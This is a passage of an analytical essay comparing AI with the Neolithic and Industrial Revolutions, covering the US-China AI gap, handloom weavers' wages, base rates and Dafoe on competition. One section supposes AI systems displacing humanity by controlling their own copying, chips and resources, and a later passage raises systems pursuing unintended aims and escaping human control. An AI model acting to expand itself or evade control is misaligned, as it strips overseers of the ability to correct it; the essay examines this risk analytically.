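Domesticated animals are the clearest example of a population that grew without its members living better. There are over a billion cattle, while their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in the seventeenth century. Chickens are even more numerous. They can live for years, but those raised for meat usually die at about six weeks old.

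### How long a lead in AI lasts

The first companies and countries to build advanced AI may not stay ahead. Competition between the United States and China is the best current test, and the gap narrowed quickly in 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In July, China's Moonshot released Kimi K3, which an analyst in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) called the best open-weight model.

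By late November the outlook for China had worsened. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of American export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). This is a forecast, and one cannot convert a percentage of performance into months, so it does not show that the gap had already widened.

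The gap in computing power is much larger than the gap in models. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Two sites can't represent two countries, but the difference is so large that Chinese developers must be using their chips very efficiently.

How they do so is contested. In July Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were catching up through unauthorised distillation, and it called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in such controls. US agencies also accused six Chinese firms of unauthorised distillation. But analysts cited in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) think distillation is only part of the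 explanation, and that Chinese laboratories have also become more efficient. Both explanations are probably right, since a company short of chips has good reason to distil other companies' models and to become more efficient.

Chip controls seem to slow Chinese developers without stopping them. The gap in models reached its record low while the controls, which date from 2022, were in force. They did not then cover chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended them to many of those chips. If Moonshot's fears about losing access to rented chips are justified, the new rule will have more effect than the old ones. Controls also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, said in December that Huawei's chips already handled substantial traffic for one of its models, though running a model is easier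 than training a new one.

A lag of nine months matters more when progress is fast. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a developer nine months behind has 2^(−9/12), or about 59 per cent, of the leader's ability. If the measure doubles every six months, the same lag leaves the developer with about 35 per cent. So as progress speeds up, a country could stay nine months behind the leader and still fall further behind in what its models can do.

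### Whether latecomers can catch up

Eurasia kept its early lead over the Americas for thousands of years, partly because an ocean stopped wheat, horses and iron from spreading there. Within western Eurasia, late starters received crops and animals that other regions had spent millennia domesticating, and eventually overtook those regions. AI developers' situation is much closer to western Eurasia's. They read one another's papers, hire one another's staff and can query one another's products, so I expect a lead in AI to erode unless something prevents copying.

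A developer could protect its lead by keeping its best model for its own use, which gives rivals no answers to train on. It might then use the model to speed up its research and move further ahead, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest is possible. Rivals can use AI in their research too, so the lead grows only if the leader's advantage builds up faster than its methods leak out. Nobody knows whether it will. Even a short lead might be enough to gain a lasting military or commercial advantage.

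Most countries will not build the most capable models, but they may still do well, as Denmark did without inventing farming. A country can rent AI from abroad or download an open-weight model, and it may gain more than the inventor if its firms and institutions use the technology better. Renting is risky, though, because a foreign supplier or its government can cut off the service. Neither can cut off an open-weight model that the country runs on its own computers.

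### Whether AI systems could be the group that expands

The possible winners considered so far are companies and countries. A more disturbing comparison treats AI systems as the farmers and all of humanity as the foragers. Farmers could displace foragers without being cleverer or wishing them harm. AI systems can multiply far faster than farming families, and they compete with people for electricity and some kinds of work.

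The comparison fails at present because AI systems do not control whether they multiply. A farming couple decided for themselves whether to clear another field, whereas companies decide how many copies of a model to run, own what those copies earn, and can switch them off. In this respect AI systems are more like wheat or cattle, which spread across the world because people found them useful.

The number of AI systems could gradually come to depend less on human decisions if people let the systems run companies, order chips and decide how many copies of themselves to make. To keep expanding when people wanted them to stop, the systems would also need goals that favored expansion, and their training might or might not produce such goals.

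Europe's foragers survived in part because some of them had children with farmers, which people and AI systems cannot do. AI systems learn from human writing, so much of our culture could survive if they replaced us, but that would be little comfort to the people replaced. We also do not know whether AI systems can be well or badly off, so a world full of them might contain no one who benefited. Whether people stay in the farmers' position or end up in the foragers' depends above all on who decides how many copies of AI systems run and what resources they may use.

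## How far one ancient case can support a forecast about AI

The right historical comparison for AI would change if people no longer did most of the world's work, or no longer decided how many copies of an AI system to run. In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), Garfinkel treats today's AI as an emerging general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly because they meet many obstacles. If AI replaced human labour in most fields, Garfinkel thinks the closest analogues would be the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions.

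The comparison with farming is therefore of little use unless AI will eventually do most human work. Anyone who expects that to happen within ten years can learn from two cases, one of which is the Neolithic transition. In 2026, when American workers used generative AI for about 6 per cent of their working hours, electricity was the better guide.

### Opposite lessons from the same history

O'Lemmon (2022), in *The worst mistake 2.0?*, applies Diamond's complaints about farming to the digital revolution, which he thinks AI is speeding up. He likens the class divisions Diamond blamed on farming to the gap between people with and without digital skills, the poor health to the effects of heavy screen use on the young, and the concentrated power to the control of data by a handful of companies.

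His health comparison is weak. He compares Diamond's figures for Greece and Turkey, where men's height fell by about 15 cm, with studies that found less grey matter in people addicted to the internet. That drop in height is about five times the loss that living conditions seem to explain across Neolithic Europe. The brain studies concern people with a disorder, whose brains may have differed before they went online.

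The comparison of power is better because it includes a mechanism. Specialists who claimed to read the will of the gods helped legitimise early rulers, and ordinary people could not check their methods. Technology companies now decide what billions of people see, also by methods outsiders can't easily inspect. But O'Lemmon deliberately leaves out mass unemployment and machines that escape human control, two of the main reasons for comparing AI with farming. He concludes only that things will get worse if current trends continue.

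*Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) gives a hopeful account of the same history, in which farming freed people from food insecurity, machines freed them from much physical drudgery, and AI is now freeing them from routine mental work. The claim about farming is doubtful for the first farmers, who could go hungry after one bad harvest, but it fits rich countries today quite well. Optimists and pessimists often disagree because they are looking at different periods. Their choice of period matters for policy too, since the research organisation RAND notes that people already use answers to the question "What is AI like?" to justify proposals for governing it.

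### The argument that great transitions hurt those who live through them

A more careful pessimist can accept that farming and industry made later generations better off, but argue that both harmed most of the people who lived through them and that AI probably will too. On this view, the bad period lasted about 10,000 years for farming and 100 for industry, and might last about one year for AI. One proponent offers odds of 2 to 1 that, if superintelligent AI has produced at least a moderately good future by 2040, people will widely agree that it did more harm than good for some period along the way.

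Odds of 2 to 1 are a probability of 67 per cent, but the prediction is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a single bad month could be enough. A short bad period could still be disastrous if it included a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The prediction also doesn't imply anything about how likely a good future is. The proponent admits that two cases are very few, and that they inspired the argument, so they can't also test it independently.

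The progression from 10,000 years to 100 to one is the least reliable part. It assumes that each bad period is the same fraction of the one before, so if the first two lasted *x* and *y* years, the next will last *y*²/*x* years, which is one year for 10,000 and 100. But the evidence that farmers' health declined is strongest for a period of about 2,000 years in parts of Europe, and using 2,000 and 100 gives five years. If farming's bad period lasted 10,000 years but industry's lasted only 40, the next would last about two months.

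Nobody has identified a mechanism that would make each bad period a fixed fraction as long as the last. British workers eventually gained from new kinds of jobs, but also from sewers, labour laws and the vote, which took political effort. AI might create new jobs faster than steam did, but it is much less clear that parliaments would act a hundred times faster.

### What happened to British workers

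Historians of the Industrial Revolution have wage records as well as skeletons, so they can test more directly whether a great transition harmed the people who lived through it. MIT's May 2026 brief *What can the early Industrial Revolution teach us about technology and work* describes what happened to cotton weavers. In the late eighteenth century, machines made it much cheaper to spin cotton into yarn. Weavers, who worked by hand at home or in small workshops, were suddenly in demand and earned good money. The power loom then automated weaving as well.

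In 1806 handloom weavers earned about twice as much as workers in cotton factories, but by 1820 they earned 25 per cent less. Their real pay fell to about a quarter of its peak and then kept falling. Meanwhile, cotton grew from 1 per cent of the British economy in the early 1780s to at least 7 per cent in 1813.

Hundreds of thousands of handloom weavers stayed in the trade anyway. Many resisted factory work because it was dangerous and left them no control over their day. Factories also hired too few people to absorb them, and Lancashire, where many lived, had no other booming industry. They still outnumbered factory workers two to one in 1820, and their numbers did not fall until the 1830s. Their pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared, as we would expect if the cost of a machine set the wage.

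The brief draws on the economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), who argue that new machines raise wages only if the machines create new tasks or more demand for related work and workers have enough power to claim a share of the gains. The weavers had no legal right to bargain collectively and little political voice. Ricardo at first believed that machinery must benefit workers, but he changed his mind after watching the weavers' decline.

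Factories had already destroyed hand spinning in the late eighteenth century, as the British Academy's *Stranded spinsters* describes. Hand spinners were almost all women and children who worked at home, and historians long neglected them. The machines that ruined the spinners also enriched the weavers, so some households probably lost one income while another rose.

For the working class as a whole, incomes stagnated more than they fell. In *Pessimism Perpetuated*, Feinstein adjusted real earnings for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of city life, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s, or at most about 0.2 per cent a year. His estimate is on the pessimistic side of a long debate. According to Econlib, pessimists see no marked improvement until the 1840s or 1850s, while most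 optimists think living standards were rising by the 1810s or 1820s, if not earlier.

Historians also disagree about why workers gained so little. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that real wages stood still while output per worker rose, and kept pace with it only after the mid-nineteenth century. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours new technology, argues that there was little to share. It puts growth in output per worker at less than 0.4 per cent a year from 1770 to 1830, and adds that bad harvests and war debts held incomes down. At that rate, output per worker would have risen by at most 27 per cent in sixty years. If wages were flat into the 1820s, as the MIT brief reports, workers received little even of this modest gain.

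Stagnation may have been better than what would have happened without industry. England's population more than doubled between the 1780s and the 1850s. In the simple Malthusian model, where income per person is inversely proportional to the square root of population, doubling the population without raising productivity would cut income per person by about 29 per cent. Industry may have prevented such a fall, though it probably also encouraged some of the population growth. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, concludes that the First Industrial Revolution is "not a template" for a technology that does major harm to workers' living standards. He still sees a need for help with the disruption, and the University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* reports his warning that governments must make it easier for people to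 move into new work.

Wages also don't measure health. Death rates were high in the crowded factory towns, especially among children. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* reports that real wages grew most in industrial areas, but that conclusions about health depend on whether one looks at a region, the whole country or the world. A farm labourer who moved to Manchester might have earned more and died younger. An article for LSE (2022) therefore combines income, life expectancy, working time and inequality in a single index. Anyone building such an index has to decide how much income a year of life is worth.

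Industrialization ruined some large groups of workers and left the average family's income almost unchanged for two generations. That is a serious warning about AI, but it does not show that industrialization harmed most people who lived through it.

### Choosing the cases to count

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases in which something happened. The cases they count are the reference class. A raw share is misleading when there are very few cases, since two harmful transitions out of two would make harm look certain. Laplace's rule of succession corrects for this by adding one imaginary case of each kind. If *s* of *n* past cases were harmful, the chance that the next one will be is

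(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

If farming and industry were both harmful, the rule gives 3/4, or 75 per cent. It assumes that, before anyone looked at the cases, every underlying rate of harm was equally likely. On that assumption, the 95 per cent range for the true rate runs from 29 to 99 per cent, so two cases rule out very little. The answer also changes with the reference class:

| Cases counted | Harmful | Chance that the next is harmful |
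|---|---|---|
| Farming, industry, writing and iron | 4 of 4 | 83% |
| Farming and industry | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| The same, but with industry judged harmless on balance | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Seven regions that took up farming, judged by height | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| Farming, industry, vaccines, refrigeration and washing machines | 2 of 5 | 43% |

Each row involves a debatable judgment. Early writing helped officials collect taxes, and people made iron into swords as well as ploughs, but Kohler and colleagues found less inequality where people smelted iron. The row on height treats the regions in Stock and colleagues' study as separate cases. In three of them, height fell for a long time, but it began falling before people there depended on crops. Farming began independently in several places, so counting it as a single event is also a choice.

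Vaccines, refrigerators and washing machines met a need directly and helped their users almost at once, whereas farming and industry reorganised how people worked, which tends to favour those who already have power. This distinction is sensible and could justify leaving the first three out of the table. AI that replaced most labour would clearly belong with farming. But someone who chooses a distinction after seeing which technologies did harm can easily choose one that suits their argument. Electricity also reorganised work, yet many people benefited soon after they were connected.

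Garfinkel's distinction is a reason to separate the two kinds of case instead of pooling them. If three out of three technologies were harmless, Laplace's rule gives a 20 per cent chance that the next will do harm. Suppose the chance of harm from AI is 20 per cent if it remains an ordinary technology and 75 per cent if it replaces most human labour. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally likely would put the overall chance of harm at about 48 per cent. Most of the disagreement is over how likely that replacement is, which archaeology can't settle.

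Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, uses three comparisons rather than choosing one. He likens AI to nuclear technology in its risk of catastrophe, to the Industrial Revolution in its effect on work, and to earlier computing in how it spreads. He recommends strict safety checks based on the nuclear comparison, and retraining and wage insurance based on the industrial one. Governments can do both, so this is a reasonable way to make policy even though it yields no single forecast.

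His claim that new institutions eventually brought every past disruption under control is less convincing. One of his examples is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, animals, people and diseases between the Americas and the Old World after 1492. European states adapted to it, but many American societies did not survive it.

Makrehchi also proposes signs that would show AI is leaving the familiar pattern. One would be AI systems substantially improving their own training without human oversight. Another would be changes that overwhelm labour markets, schools and courts within months instead of giving them years to adapt. By late 2026, AI was helping to speed up research at Anthropic, but people still directed the work, and the wider labour market showed no such shock.

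### Whether anyone could have steered farming

Early farmers' experience may be a poor guide for people who know more if the farmers could have avoided the harm but failed to see it coming, and it is a more worrying precedent if they could not have avoided it. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, discussed this question with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in February 2025. He cited the agricultural revolution as a trend that human wishes alone cannot explain, because the median person's health and welfare probably fell.

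Scholars who study technology disagree about such trends. Determinists think that technology follows its own course and reshapes society. Constructivists examine how people developed particular machines, and find choices and dead ends at every stage. Dafoe noticed that the more closely scholars look, the more choice they find, and he thinks each view can be right at its own scale. He imagines a scientist who observes that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead but can't explain why. Colleagues who study how wind makes waves would be wrong to dismiss the pattern just because its cause is unknown.

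Dafoe proposes that competition causes long historical trends. A new technology only opens a door, he says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Once one group gains an advantage, the others have to adopt the technology or lose resources to that group. Richerson and colleagues' competitive ratchet is the same mechanism applied to farming.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. Japan already had guns, but in his account the government brought the gunmakers together and paid them to stop making guns. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and the government that emerged set out to learn everything it could from the West. Historians dispute how completely Japan gave up guns, and the sea made it unusually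 hard to invade. But the case suggests that a society can refuse a useful technology only as long as its rivals are unable or unwilling to force it to change.

Early farmers had considerable choice about how to farm but very little about whether farming spread. Many villages kept inequality low for a thousand years or more, and some communities farmed for only part of the year, but none could decide whether the rest of the continent farmed. Countries may be in a similar position with AI. A government can decide how to support people who lose their jobs, or whether the police may use AI to watch protesters, even if it cannot stop development abroad.

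Constructivists worry that people who hear that AI is inevitable will stop imagining alternatives. Dafoe also works for a company competing to build AI, and such companies benefit if the public believes that competition leaves no choice. He still wants people to put effort where competition will not undo it, for instance by developing safety measures early. Engineers could have invented the seat belt before the car, which would have saved drivers from waiting decades for it.

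### Differences that could break the comparison

People can watch many of AI's effects as they happen, an advantage the first farmers lacked, as O'Lemmon points out. This should make a better outcome more likely, but perhaps only slightly. Dafoe says that steering a technology requires identifying two workable paths and predicting where each leads. Even Ricardo misjudged machinery until he saw what it did to the weavers. Foresight also gives people a reason to race. Companies and governments invest in AI partly because they fear that rivals will develop it first, whereas no Neolithic village, as far as anyone knows, hurried to farm because it feared that the next valley would do so first.

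Existing institutions are a stronger reason to expect a better outcome, though they will help only if governments use them. Workers in many countries can now vote and bargain collectively, and Kishtainy notes that governments have policy tools their predecessors lacked in the early nineteenth century. Scholars he cites recommend developing AI for education and health, where more individual teaching and treatment could create work for people. But real wages in many leading economies have been flat since the late twentieth century, even though productivity rose and those countries had elections and welfare states throughout.

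A faster transition would shorten any bad period but also concentrate the harm. Losing 5 per cent of one's income over a 40-year career costs two years' pay, and so does losing 40 per cent for five years. The sudden loss is harder to bear, because a family can adjust to a slightly lower income but may lose its home if its income falls by almost half. Neolithic communities usually had generations to adapt. If AI took over an occupation in five years, most of its workers would be mid-career. Speed therefore makes temporary support more important, even if the eventual gains are large.

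The largest difference is that AI can act, while wheat and power looms had no goals. AI agents already carry out tasks by themselves, and future systems might pursue aims that nobody intended. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and that the resulting systems will be so capable that arguments about AI's limits will no longer matter. If this forecast is right, the arrival of a more capable species might be a closer precedent than farming. Neanderthals died out after modern humans spread into Europe, although researchers still debate the cause.

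AI that can act might also prevent harm, for example by finding treatments or warning of dangers that people miss, so it widens the range of outcomes in both directions. But every technology in the table of base rates remained under human control, so the percentages don't include the risk of people losing control of AI.
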